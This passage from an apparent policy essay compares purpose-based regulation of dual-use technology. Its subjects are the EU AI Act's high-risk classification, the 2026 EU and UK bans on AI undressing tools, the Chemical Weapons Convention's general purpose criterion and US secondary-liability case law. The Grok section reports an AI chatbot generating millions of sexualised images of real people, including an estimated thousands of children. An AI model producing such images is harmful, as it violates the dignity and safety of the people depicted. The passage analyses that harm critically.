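These duties would do little for the retailer's applicants, because the effect of one shop's unfair shortlist would not be large enough to count as systemic. The effect on fundamental rights might be large enough if thousands of employers used the same model and it marked down the same group of people every time.

Other misuse is covered by neither set of rules. Annex III is mostly about institutions with power over people, such as employers, schools, police forces and border authorities, and is much less useful against private wrongdoers. The Commission notes that location data is normally not biometric and so falls outside the annex's entries on biometrics. An aerial detector that shows where people are, without identifying them, would therefore probably not be high-risk on that ground, even if its maker could foresee that stalkers would buy it. A small vision model is also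 unlikely to pose a systemic risk. In 2026 lawmakers closed one gap of this kind by specifically banning AI tools that undress people in images, but they did not change the general test.

### Is the purpose test worth keeping?

The main argument for classifying systems by purpose is that it keeps the rules proportionate. The European Commission says in its draft that a closed list of uses avoids unnecessary burdens for most systems, even within the eight sensitive areas. If capability decided which systems were high-risk, the seller of a general assistant would have to prepare it for recruitment, exam marking, credit scoring and asylum claims, because it can attempt all of them, even if most of its customers only want help with emails. Those customers would be no safer, and although a large company could perhaps afford the work, a small one might leave the European market.

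This is a good reason not to treat every assistant as high-risk, but it doesn't justify letting a seller ignore what its customers do. BSA says that an upstream provider has "no visibility into or control over" someone else's change. That is often false when the provider runs the assistant itself, because it could notice an account uploading hundreds of CVs and asking for scores, and could warn the customer or block the requests.

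BSA's position leaves room for a duty of this kind. In a BSA statement, Hadrien Valembois, its policy director for the region, said that classification should reflect what a system is "designed *and used* to do" (emphasis added). A seller could keep its exclusion as long as it made reasonable efforts to enforce it, and lose it if it did nothing despite knowing that many customers were screening applicants. This would cost far less than full high-risk compliance for every assistant. It would require some monitoring of customers' requests, which would reduce their privacy, but a seller could limit the intrusion by looking only for patterns typical of Annex III uses. Paragraph 12 of the draft doesn't go this far, since it judges providers by what they publish about their systems.

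## Bans on AI tools that undress people, and the case of Grok

In the last days of 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, a general-purpose chatbot, to undress people in real photographs. Elon Musk's company xAI had not sold Grok for that purpose, so a ban on tools *intended* for undressing people would have been hard to apply to it. In 2026 the EU adopted a ban that also covers providers who could foresee such images and did too little to prevent them. The UK created a criminal offence that depends on what a reasonable person would think a tool was for.

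### Eleven days of images

On 29 December, X gave its users a feature for altering real photos, according to The Independent. Users sent requests to Grok's public account on X, which posted the results for anyone to see. Interest surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reported that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between then and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

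Conger and colleagues, writing for the New York Times, gave two estimates of how many of these images were sexual, one from the newspaper and one from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a group that studies online abuse.

| | New York Times | CCDH |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 31 December to 8 January | 29 December to 8 January |
| All Grok images | 4.4 million | 4.6 million |
| Images examined | 525,000 | 20,000, chosen at random |
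| What counted | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of anyone |
| Share | At least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated total | 1.8 million | 3 million |

Both teams used AI to classify the images, and the Times checked a selection by hand. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the CCDH's raw count as 12,995 of the 20,000 images, including those of people in underwear or swimwear. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* notes that the CCDH did not consider users' prompts, so its total mixes altered photos of real people with images Grok made from text alone. The number of people undressed against their will could therefore be well below three million and still be very large.

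The CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and estimated from these that there were more than 23,000 in all. With so few cases, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and even the lower figure would be about 1,700 a day.

X limited image creation to paying users on 8 or 9 January (reports differ). This greatly reduced the number of images but, as Engadget complained, also made altering people's photos a premium feature. On 14 January X said that nobody could use Grok's account any longer to make images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis. Grok then ignored most requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. When Conger and colleagues published their article on 22 January, the restrictions did not cover Grok's separate app and website, where users could still make sexual content in private.

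X added the second restriction 16 days after launching the feature, so a partial safeguard was probably available before the launch. This matters for any rule about what a supplier should have done.

### Was Grok an undressing tool?

Dedicated undressing apps existed long before Grok's new feature. Imran Ahmed, who runs the CCDH, told the Times that none had matched Grok's ease of use or its distribution through a large platform. A purpose test works well on a dedicated app because the app does one thing and is usually advertised for it.

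Whether a ban based on purpose would cover Grok depends on what "purpose" means. Grok's built-in function was general, since people used it to answer questions and edit all sorts of pictures. Its supplier's public statements didn't promote undressing people either, since X said it had "zero tolerance" for non-consensual nudity. A regulator could have cited Musk's bikini picture as a kind of advertising, but he presumably agreed to appear in it, so it is weak evidence that he was promoting images of people who hadn't consented. Only Grok's actual use supports applying the ban. By the CCDH's count, most of the images it produced in those eleven days were sexual, though making images was only part of what it did.

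A law limited to dedicated apps would therefore not have covered Grok unless a court was willing to infer Grok's purpose from a few days of use. EU governments initially favored something close to such a law. Their negotiating position of March 2026 focused on "nudifier apps" and AI-generated child abuse material, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The European Parliament proposed an equivalent ban on non-consensual intimate content, and the final text describes the conditions for a breach in more detail than either position.

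### The two grounds of the EU ban

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus that also postponed the high-risk rules, added two prohibitions to Article 5 of the AI Act. Point (ba) covers realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. Point (bb) covers child sexual abuse material, with an exception for lawful activities such as police investigations. Both have applied since 2 December 2026.

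A new paragraph, Article 5(1a), specifies when a provider breaks these bans by putting a system on the market. Either of two grounds is enough:

- **Purpose.** Generating the forbidden material is the system's intended purpose.
- **Foreseeable outcome without safeguards.** The system's design, training, capabilities or features make the material "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. These have to reliably prevent the material and correct misuse that people observe or report.

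The second ground has several parts, and a regulator must establish all of them. A tool's ability to produce nudity is not enough, and recital 12 (part of the regulation's explanatory preamble) confirms that providers may go on developing image-making capabilities. The provider of a well-guarded editor also does not break the ban merely because it can foresee that some users will try to undress a classmate.

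This test assigns responsibility to the supplier much as Walzer's duty to minimise harm would. Under the rules for high-risk classification, a provider that consistently excludes a use can avoid the duty to plan for it. But under Article 5(1a), such a disclaimer may defeat the first ground but not the second, because users' behaviour is just as foreseeable after the provider forbids it.

Deployers face only a purpose test. A marketing agency that recolours shoes in a badly guarded image editor does nothing wrong, even though the provider should not have sold the editor in that state. The agency breaks the ban if it deliberately uses an AI system to make forbidden material, even if the system is lawful and the agency has to get round its safeguards. Producing such an image by accident does not break the ban. The difference between the two tests is sensible because a deployer knows what it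 is trying to make, while a provider has to plan for many users with different aims.

Most people who sent requests to Grok were probably not deployers under the AI Act, because its definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use. The ban on use therefore wouldn't apply to a teenager at home who uses AI to make a nude image of a classmate. Such cases are left to other laws, including criminal law.

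The ban is also narrower than news coverage of Grok might suggest. Recital 12 excludes partly nude pictures in which intimate parts stay covered and nobody is engaged in explicit activity. If Grok edited a woman's photo to show her in an ordinary bikini without her consent, the ban would often not protect her, although she might have a claim under privacy or image rights. Neither of the published estimates shows how many of the images would fall under the ban. Lawmakers drew the line there to leave room for uses such as trying on clothes virtually, but the ban therefore excludes much of what made people angry in January.

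### What counts as an adequate safeguard

Recital 12 lists possible measures, including cleaning the training data, training a model to refuse, filtering requests and outputs, restricting use, and detecting abuse. A provider doesn't need all of them, but its measures must be reasonable for its system, match the state of the art, and demonstrably prevent the material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. The provider must also allow for known and foreseeable ways of getting around the measures that don't require significant technical modification.

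Article 5(1a) requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material, but its recital sets a slightly different standard by accepting a sufficient reduction. Suppose users ask an editor for a million forbidden images in a week and its filters stop 99% of them. The editor still produces 10,000 images, so its safeguards are hardly reliable. Whether they are adequate may depend on how well rival editors do. If rivals let through one request in 10,000, a provider that lets through one in 100 is behind the state of the art and will struggle to defend itself.

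Filtering is easier here than in most dual-use cases because the picture an undressing tool produces is itself harmful, and software can check for it before anyone sees it. An aerial detector, by contrast, draws the same box round a person whether a rescue team or a militia is using it, and any harm comes later.

Software can't detect from a picture whether the person in it consented. A provider can solve this by refusing to make any realistic nude image of an identifiable person, or by collecting proof of consent. Recital 12 calls for reliable proof where a system is intended for intimate images. Refusing altogether limits a general image editor very little, since few of its users have a good reason to need such images. Users of medical software more often do, and the recital allows for this, including in emergencies when a patient can't consent.

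After launch, a provider that runs its own service must also correct problems that it sees or that others report, and the recital suggests that it could track methods of misuse within the limits of privacy law. X's January restrictions are the sort of correction the regulation would require, but blocking bikini images on one account would look incomplete if an app and a website left open still produced the forbidden material.

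Providers of openly released systems have the same basic duty to prevent foreseeable misuse, but the recital adjusts what they must do when somebody gets round their safeguards. Their corrective measures need only be reasonable given how they released and distributed the system, for example as open source. A lab can't recall a published model, but it can clean its training data and test the model before release, and it can improve the next version. The recital is most flexible about what a lab must do once it has lost control of the model, so an open provider that did little before release can't use that loss of control as an excuse.

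### How the older bans differ

Some of the AI Act's original prohibitions cover a system's effects as well as its purpose. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned systems that use manipulative techniques, or exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation, with the "objective" or the "effect" of materially distorting their behaviour. The distortion must also cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A provider can therefore break these bans without intending to distort anyone's behaviour.

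An "effect" test, which would ban every image tool that produced non-consensual nudity, would be too strict. A provider with excellent filters would break the law as soon as one determined user got past them. Article 5(1a) avoids this by applying only when the outcome is foreseeable and reproducible and adequate safeguards are missing.

The new ban is stricter in another respect. To apply the manipulation ban, a regulator has to show that a system distorted behaviour, or was meant to, and that significant harm was at least likely. That takes evidence about people's decisions, which is hard to get. The undressing ban doesn't require separate proof of harm to each victim, because lawmakers treated the material itself as a form of sexual violence. A regulator can also test an image editor directly instead of trying to work out what its users would otherwise have done.

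### The UK's reasonable-person test

Section 99 of the UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June 2026, makes it an offence in England and Wales to make, adapt, supply or offer something "for use as a generator of purported intimate images". This covers programs, files and online services. The maximum sentence is three years in prison. Directors who consent to or connive at a company's offence also commit it, and UK nationals and UK companies can commit it abroad.

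A thing counts as being for that use if a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think so. This is still a purpose test, but the supplier doesn't control the evidence. Suppose a developer calls its app a "fashion simulator" and forbids nudity in its terms, but every review on its page describes undressing photos of women. A jury could ignore the name and the terms. American courts consider somewhat similar evidence when they decide whether a company has induced its customers to infringe copyright.

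Anyone charged under section 99 has a defence if they prove that they took all reasonable steps to prevent people from using the thing to make such images without consent. Consent appears only in this defence, so an app that makes intimate images for consenting adults could fall within the offence. Its maker would then have to prove that it had taken all reasonable steps to stop users from using photos of people who had not consented.

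The order of the questions matters most for a general tool without safeguards. Under the EU's second ground, a foreseeable outcome and missing safeguards together establish a breach. In England and Wales, prosecutors must first persuade a court that a reasonable person would see the tool as being for undressing people, and safeguards become a defence only after that. The government's *Crime and Policing Act overarching factsheet* obscures this requirement by describing the offence as covering tools that "can generate" such images, which is a capability test that Parliament did not enact.

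Separate offences cover the people who use these tools. In *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies*, Hanson and Levitt (2026) identify two offences, creating a purported intimate image of an adult and requesting that one be created. These took effect on 6 February 2026, about a month after the surge on X, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Content moderation regulation in Data Use and Access Bill*. The offences fill much of the gap that the EU ban leaves for private users, since a person can commit one by typing a request, even if they don't run a business.

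Part 5 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* deals with generators of child abuse images, in section 72 for England and Wales, section 73 for Northern Ireland and section 74 for Scotland. It will be an offence to make or adapt a thing for creating such images, and to possess or supply one made or adapted for that use. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* gives the maximum sentence as five years. The official text still marked these sections as not yet in force in late August 2026.

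Section 72 is harsher than section 99 because it makes possession a crime and has no defence of having taken all reasonable steps. A person who possesses or supplies a generator does have a defence if they prove that they neither knew nor had cause to suspect what it was. Section 72 is also narrower, because "made or adapted for use" describes a tool designed or altered for the purpose. That ordinarily excludes a general image editor, however poor its safeguards. The EU ban's foreseeability ground also applies to child abuse material, so the ban covers a careless provider whom section 72 probably wouldn't cover.

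### Three systems under both laws

Suppose one company sells an app for undressing people, another runs a general image editor with working filters, and a lab publishes an image model that other people modify. The table shows the likely result for each under the EU ban and section 99. The modified model has its own row because someone other than the lab supplies it.

| System | EU ban | UK section 99 |
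|---|---|---|
| Undressing app | Banned because of its purpose | Offence, unless its maker took all reasonable steps |
| Filtered general editor | Lawful while its safeguards are adequate | Probably lawful |
| Open model as first released | Depends on its safeguards and how easily people can misuse it | Probably lawful |
| Open model modified for undressing | Banned because of its purpose | Offence for whoever adapts or supplies it |

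The undressing app is the easy case. Renaming it wouldn't help its maker in England and Wales, where a reasonable person can look past the name, or in the EU, where the second ground applies if a regulator can't prove the purpose. An app that worked only with the reliably proven consent of the person in the picture could be lawful in both places, but it would have to turn away most of such apps' current customers.

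The two laws could treat the **filtered editor** differently if its provider weakens the filters. Suppose the provider launches a new editing feature without testing it, and within days thousands of people use it to make realistic nude images of strangers. The EU's second ground would apply. The UK answer is less clear, because on the first day a reasonable person might still see an ordinary photo editor. If the company were still supplying the feature unchanged after a week of public requests for such images, the same product could become a tool "for use as" an undressing generator, because the company would by then know how people used it.

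Grok resembled this case in early January, although neither law was in force then. Under the EU ban, the outcome would depend largely on how many of its images showed exposed intimate parts or explicit activity.

The **open model** raises the hardest questions. The lab can't easily claim that misuse requires significant technical modification if any user can make the model produce the forbidden material in a few minutes, but it probably can if misuse takes an engineer weeks of work. The regulation doesn't specify where the boundary lies between these cases. The lab might also argue that it published a model and not a system, since the AI Act distinguishes the two elsewhere. But the recital mentions open-source releases, which suggests that lawmakers expected the ban to cover at least some of them.

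Someone who alters the model and publishes it for undressing people is in a much weaker position, because the altered version has that intended purpose whatever the original lab meant, and section 99 expressly covers adapting a thing as well as making it. In the UK, a website that stores the file for its users does not commit the offence if it was unaware of what the file was when a user uploaded it and promptly removes it on finding out. The original lab, the modifier and the host each answer for what they did and knew, which is roughly how Lepora and Goodin's account of complicity would divide the blame.

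Once in force, Section 72 would apply equally to a dedicated generator and a deliberately modified model, and knowingly keeping a copy of either would be an offence. It would probably not apply to the filtered editor or to the open model in its original form.

### Objections to the EU ban

Providers can fairly complain that the ban is vague. One subparagraph uses the words "reasonable", "adequate", "reliably" and "significant", and a provider that misjudges them risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover. The Commission published draft guidelines only when the ban began to apply, so providers had to comply before they knew how the regulator would interpret these words. The draft is open for comment until 8 January 2027.

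A rule that covers general tools has to be somewhat vague. A fixed list of approved filters would be clearer, but a provider could install every filter on the list and keep operating after users had learned to bypass them. Courts also judge whether drivers and doctors took "reasonable" care without a complete list of what that requires. The uncertainty hardly affects the makers of undressing apps, who know what they are selling. For general editing tools, the final guidelines could reduce the uncertainty by describing a standard test and the failure rate that a good system should achieve.

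A ban on intimate images could also restrict legitimate work. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) welcomed the proposed ban in April in *Addition to the AI Act*, a policy brief for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, but warned that lawmakers had to exclude legitimate uses. The final text largely does this. It permits material made with consent, and recital 12 also excludes cartoonish depictions and nude images of unidentifiable people from the ban. Changing the background of an existing intimate picture doesn't count as manipulation unless the change exposes more of the body or alters the sexual activity shown. A cautious provider may still block lawful art, because its filters can't judge every case and nobody will fine it for refusing too much.

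Open developers object that, unlike companies that host their models, they can't fix a filter after release. They also worry that if "state of the art" means whatever the richest company can afford, small projects may stop publishing image models. The requirement that measures be reasonable for the specific system should prevent this if regulators take it seriously. But a lower standard for every open release would be a mistake. It would reward companies for publishing a model instead of hosting it, even though the person in the picture suffers the same harm and the company has less power to prevent further abuse.

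The way lawmakers passed the ban is harder to defend. The Commission's proposal of November 2025 didn't include it, so the ban didn't go through the preparation that normally comes before a proposal. In comments compiled by the Council of the EU (2026) in March, one government, apparently discussing this ban, agreed that the issue needed action but didn't want it to delay the rest of the package. That government was still waiting for the Council's lawyers to analyse whether the proposal belonged in the package. The regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July, which gave providers a little over four months to prepare.

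AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* objects that lawmakers put the bans into a file they presented as technical simplification, even though the AI Act has its own procedure for reviewing prohibited practices. It accepts that the harms are severe but argues that the "headline ban" draws attention away from delayed safeguards and new loopholes in the same package. It summarises EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by nine civil-society groups including Amnesty International. The joint paper's subtitle calls the package a rollback of AI safeguards.

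This objection applies mostly to the rest of the package and does little to show that the ban is badly written. The detail of Article 5(1a) suggests that negotiators thought hard about general tools and their users. Waiting for the ordinary review would also have left people unprotected for longer. The haste probably shows most in what the text leaves undefined, such as how much modification is "significant".

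### Enforcement so far

The first official steps were directed at online platforms rather than the makers of undressing tools. On 2 December, the Commission sent requests for information to Google Play, the Apple App Store, Google Search and Meta, as it announced in *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. It asked whether undressing apps were available or circulating through their services and what they were doing about it. The Commission made the requests under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. A request for information is not a finding that anyone has broken the law, and the announcement named no provider under investigation for breaching the new ban.

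Starting with app stores makes sense because an anonymous developer outside the EU may ignore a fine that nobody can collect, but will lose most of its customers if they can't find or download the app. This approach doesn't help with general chatbots, because no app store would remove one for having an image editor.

*EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) describes national market surveillance authorities as the primary enforcers. A case like Grok's would instead go to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. It has exclusive authority over systems built into very large online platforms such as X, and over most systems whose provider also makes the underlying general-purpose model. People can complain to the responsible authority or go to court.

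Michael McNamara, who helped lead the Parliament's work on the regulation, told Kitson's outlet that victims previously had to seek a remedy after finding an image of themselves, and that the EU was now "stopping it at source". That is a realistic aim for a hosted service, because the provider can block a request before the image is made. But openly released models that people have already modified will keep working on those people's own computers, whatever the AI Office decides.

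## The Chemical Weapons Convention: a purpose-based ban on dual-use materials

The EU's ban on undressing tools covers general image editors only because lawmakers added a test of foreseeable outcomes to the test of purpose. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997 with 193 member states, bans a whole class of weapons by purpose, although many of the materials it covers are ordinary industrial goods. Its definition of a weapon includes a condition about the types and quantities of chemicals, so inspectors can check more than the owner's stated purpose.

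### The general purpose criterion

The treaty set up the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) to oversee it. Article II classifies toxic chemicals and their precursors (the chemicals used to make them) as chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The exception applies only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". This rule is known as the general purpose criterion.

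There are four permitted kinds of purpose:

- peaceful ones, such as industry, farming, research and medicine
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons
- military purposes that don't depend on using a chemical's toxicity as a method of warfare
- law enforcement, including riot control

Article II defines a toxic chemical by capability, as one whose action on life processes can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals. The purpose test then exempts legitimate uses. *What is a chemical weapon?*, a post on disarmament researcher Jean Pascal Zanders's blog The Trench, points out that toxic chemicals are therefore prohibited by default. Google's 2018 clause had the opposite default, since it allowed a technology unless its principal purpose was to injure people.

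The Convention also does not need to rank purposes. Suppose a factory sells 95% of its chlorine to waterworks and puts the other 5% into bombs. The factory's principal purpose is water treatment, but the chlorine in the bombs is still a chemical weapon.

The treaty applies a narrower test to equipment. Munitions count as chemical weapons only if they were "specifically designed" to cause harm through toxic chemicals. The US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention* explains that artillery and aircraft able to deliver such chemicals are not covered. Without that limit, most armed forces would have had to scrap their aircraft. The treaty also bars member states from helping any other state, company or person do what it forbids its members to do.

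### Checking a purpose by its quantities

An inspector can't observe an intention but can estimate the type and amount of a chemical that a stated purpose requires, and compare that with what is there. OPCW's *What Is A Chemical Weapon?*, a fact sheet from 2000, calls this the principle of consistency. For example, if a laboratory says it keeps a nerve agent for medical research, a few grams would be plausible but several tonnes would not.

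A mismatch between the chemicals held and their declared purpose counts against the owner even if no document mentions weapons. A match is weaker evidence of compliance, since a state could keep its stocks within plausible limits and divert them later. Inspectors still have better evidence than regulators under the EU AI Act, who rely mostly on what the provider has written about intended purpose. A chemical company also writes its own declaration, but inspectors can check it against what is in the storage tanks.

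The treaty sorts the most worrying chemicals into three schedules, largely by how much legitimate use they have, to decide what states must declare and where inspectors go. The OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* states that the schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons", so a chemical missing from all three can still be a chemical weapon.

| | Schedule 1 | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 |
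|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate use | Little or none | Some, but not in large commercial quantities | Often in large commercial quantities |
| Example | Sarin | BZ, an incapacitating agent | Phosgene |
| Limit or threshold for declaration | At most 1 tonne per state | From 1 kg to 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical | 30 tonnes a year |
| Routine inspections | Systematic at declared facilities | Above 10 kg to 10 tonnes a year | Above 200 tonnes a year |
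| Main check | Declared quantities are correct | Nobody has diverted the chemical | Activities match the declaration |

Declarations must state what the chemicals are for. For a Schedule 2 chemical, a site must specify whether it uses the chemical itself, sells it to another company or exports it, and to which countries. A state that sends Schedule 3 chemicals to a country outside the treaty must get a certificate that names the end users and states what they will use the chemicals for.

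Inspectors can visit only some of the sites. Each year, a state can receive at most three inspections plus 5% of the number of Schedule 3 sites and other large chemical plants it has declared, up to a total of 20. A country with 100 such sites would receive no more than eight inspections, so deterrence depends on companies not knowing which sites will be chosen.

### Two phosgene plants

Phosgene was a weapon in the First World War and is now an ingredient in many commercial products. Suppose two sites in the same country produce it, and both declare that they use it to make plastics. The small site produces 150 tonnes a year and the large one 900.

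Both sites have to declare their production because it exceeds 30 tonnes. The small site reports a range of 30 to 200 tonnes, and the large one reports 200 to 1,000. Only the large site exceeds the 200-tonne threshold for routine inspection. If the OPCW selects it, inspectors give at least 120 hours' notice and normally stay for up to 24 hours. They can take samples to look for undeclared chemicals.

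Suppose the large site's plastics line uses 880 tonnes of phosgene and a neighbouring factory confirms that it bought the other 20. Those quantities fit the stated purpose. The small site makes only a sixth as much, but it is the suspicious one because its line can use only 60 tonnes and nobody can account for the remaining 90. Unless the site's owner can show another permitted use, those 90 tonnes fall outside the exception in Article II.

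Yet no routine inspection would discover this, because the small site is below the threshold. Another member state would have to suspect something and request a challenge inspection. The accused state can't refuse the inspection and may get as little as 12 hours' notice, although the OPCW's Executive Council can stop it by a three-quarters vote (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, *Governing dual-use technologies*, 2024).

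The UK government's guidance *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025) applies the 30-tonne threshold to the entire site, so dividing production between several plants there wouldn't avoid the declaration. A separate site making 20 tonnes of phosgene would have nothing to declare, but the phosgene would still be a chemical weapon if the site's owner intended it for shells.

Even a large Schedule 3 site might not get a thorough check of its purpose. Inspectors there can see records only if the inspected state agrees that this would help, and their particular task is to confirm that nobody is producing Schedule 1 chemicals. At Schedule 2 sites, inspectors get access to records to rule out diversion. The treaty is therefore least intrusive where a chemical has the most legitimate uses, which limits the burden on industry but leaves more of the owner's claim about purpose unchecked.

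### Why the drafters chose purpose

The idea of a purpose-based ban is older than the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Trench traces it to technical committees of the League of Nations and a draft disarmament treaty for the conference of 1932 to 1934.

A fixed list would be easier to apply, but chemists could invent an agent that isn't on it. According to the US government's analysis, the treaty's definition covers known, unknown and future toxic chemicals. In 2018, attackers in England used a nerve agent from the Novichok family against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer. Member states added such agents to Schedule 1 only in June 2020. If the treaty had defined chemical weapons by its schedules, it would not have covered the agent until more than two years after the attack.

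AI makes it harder to keep lists of toxic chemicals complete. The Ploughshares Monitor's *The dilemma of dual-use AI* (2023) describes a drug-discovery model that suggested 40,000 possible toxic agents in six hours. Suggesting a molecule is much easier than making it, but no committee could review candidates at that rate. The purpose criterion covers anyone who makes one of these agents as a weapon, even if no committee has listed it.

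A ban on every chemical that can kill would also cover new agents, but it would shut down much of ordinary industry. The OPCW's fact sheet lists chlorine, phosgene and hydrogen cyanide among the former weapons that are now key ingredients in commercial products. The drafters had to define weapons broadly while preserving the right to make these chemicals for peaceful use.

### Similar words without inspectors

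The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has a similar purpose test. According to the US government's analysis, the treaty bans biological agents and toxins unless peaceful purposes, such as preventing disease, justify their types and quantities. But it has no formal system for checking compliance. States report annually on such things as their laboratories and vaccine plants, and a support unit with three full-time staff helps manage the reports.

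Wasil and colleagues describe the worst known violation of the Biological Weapons Convention, a secret Soviet programme called Biopreparat that ran from 1973 to 1991, employed more than 50,000 people, and stockpiled anthrax and smallpox. Other countries learned its scale from two defectors, in 1989 and 1992, rather than through the treaty.

Negotiators later tried to add verification to the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States rejected their proposal in 2001. Its ambassador said that a country could still hide a programme in facilities it hadn't declared. American officials also worried about exposing companies' proprietary information.

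The comparison suggests that the types-and-quantities wording achieves little unless someone can check them. But the comparison is imperfect, because a state willing to hide 50,000 workers might also have deceived inspectors. Quantities are also less informative in biology, because a small stock of microbes can multiply into a large one.

### Chlorine in Syria

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and continued to use chemical weapons, including chlorine, which isn't on any of the convention's schedules. According to The Trench, no negotiator in the late 1980s and early 1990s believed that anyone would choose chlorine as a weapon again, and the world produces more than 55 million tonnes of it a year, far too much to inspect.

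The quantity check does not work for chlorine because a waterworks would keep a few cylinders, and a few are enough for an attack. The military purpose of such a stock became clear only when someone dropped the cylinders on a town.

The OPCW responded by investigating attacks as well as stockpiles. Its fact-finding missions examined whether somebody had used a toxic chemical as a weapon, and in June 2018 member states gave the OPCW the power to identify who was responsible. *The CWC at 25* describes this as a shift from verifying that states had destroyed their weapons to attributing attacks. In January 2023, OPCW investigators concluded there were reasonable grounds to believe the Syrian air force had dropped chlorine cylinders on the town of Douma in April 2018.

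Punishing Syria was harder. Member states suspended its rights and privileges in the organisation in April 2021, but Russia used its vetoes at the UN Security Council to protect Syria. Wasil and colleagues wrote in 2024 that accountability was still hard to achieve. Zanders observes that Russia tends to emphasise the schedules over the general purpose criterion, which makes an unlisted chemical such as chlorine look less like a weapon.

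The purpose criterion gave investigators a clear legal standard. If the treaty had banned only a list of chemicals that left out chlorine, Syria could have argued that it didn't apply. But the criterion didn't prevent the chlorine attacks, because the evidence of purpose came from the attacks themselves.

The exception for law enforcement causes a different difficulty, because it lets police use tear gas, which the Convention bans as a method of warfare. In *Proposed Guidelines on the Status of Riot Control Agents*, Chayes, Meselson and Smith argue that riot control agents are also toxic chemicals, so the general purpose criterion applies to them. On this reading, a government that loaded tear gas into long-range artillery shells would struggle to show that the shells were meant for law enforcement.

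### What carries over to AI

Copying a model leaves no shortfall like the 90 missing tonnes. The file for an aerial detector is the same size whether a rescue team or a militia has it, and either can copy it at almost no cost. The Ploughshares Monitor cites a warning that software easily leaks or gets stolen over the internet, so a record of who first received a model may not show who has it now.

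AI may also weaken the evidence used to check compliance with the chemical treaty. The OPCW working group report *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that automated laboratories, which people can run remotely and with less expertise, could change the traditional signs of weapons activity. It also recommends using AI to process declarations and look for anomalies, with experts still making the judgements.

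**Computing power** is the most obvious substitute for tonnes. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) cites the Chemical Weapons Convention as one of its models for a system that could pause the training of very powerful AI. The system would limit the number of operations in a training run, track advanced chips and check who buys them. The paper acknowledges that any fixed threshold goes out of date as developers get the same capabilities from less computing, and suggests adjusting it based on capability tests.

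Computing power is still mainly evidence of capability. A large training run could produce a medical model or a military one, and a small detector that helps a militia would fall far below the compute threshold. The compute threshold resembles the 200-tonne threshold for phosgene, which inspectors can use to decide where to go without knowing what they will find there.

**Customisation**, such as tuning a detector on footage of particular villages, is closer to the treaty's condition about types. Evidence of it is in training data, contracts and engineers' messages, so an inspector would need access to the developer as well as the finished model.

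When the supplier hosts the system, customer records can show the quantity of use. Suppose a rescue charity says it expects to fly 50 searches a year, each producing about four hours of video, for a total of about 200 hours. If the supplier's records show 3,000 hours, mostly from night flights over the same six villages, both the quantity and the type of use conflict with the stated purpose. There may be an innocent explanation, such as a long flood, but the supplier has good reason to ask.

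This check works only if the customer declares a fairly specific purpose. Almost any request would fit a general assistant for "office work", so its use would be about as hard to monitor as chlorine's. Keeping records also reduces users' privacy somewhat, and records don't help once someone has downloaded a model or runs it on a classified network that the supplier can't see.

Wasil and colleagues suggest that an AI treaty might need inspectors to enter data centres and examine code. They expect governments to accept this only in proportion to the perceived danger. The failed protocol on biological weapons shows that concern for company secrets can also weigh against inspection. CNAS (2022), a Washington think tank, considers a ban on all military AI probably infeasible because the technology has so many civilian uses, but sees some potential for restricting specific military uses.

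The Convention's treatment of equipment supports the same conclusion, since it bans shells designed to spread poison but not aircraft. Prohibiting AI systems by default could work for those with little legitimate use, such as a detector customised to hunt civilians, but developers of general-purpose models would have to justify in advance more uses than anyone could list.

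## Courts on products that others misuse: video recorders, file sharing and firearms

Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention can sometimes find evidence of purpose in a storage tank before anyone gets hurt. American judges usually consider purpose after the harm, when victims of a product's users sue the company that supplied it. For more than forty years, the US Supreme Court has held that a company isn't liable just because it sold a useful product knowing that some customers would misuse it. The exceptions depend mostly on what the company intended.

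Most of the leading cases concern copyright. It is expensive to sue a million people who each copied a few songs, so copyright owners prefer to sue the company whose product they all used. Lawyers call liability for someone else's infringement "secondary liability".

### The video recorder

In 1976 Universal and Disney sued Sony over the Betamax, a home video recorder, because some owners taped the studios' programmes from television. The studios sought nothing from those owners, but they wanted damages and a court order that would either stop sales or force Sony to make the machine unable to record copyrighted broadcasts.

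The U.S. Supreme Court's *Sony Corporation of America v. Universal City Studios, Inc.* (1984) reports that each side surveyed several hundred video recorder owners, and both surveys found that most of them mainly recorded a programme to watch once at a later time. Many also built up libraries of tapes. Sony's instruction booklet warned that recording copyrighted material might be illegal, and the company had no contact with users after the sale.

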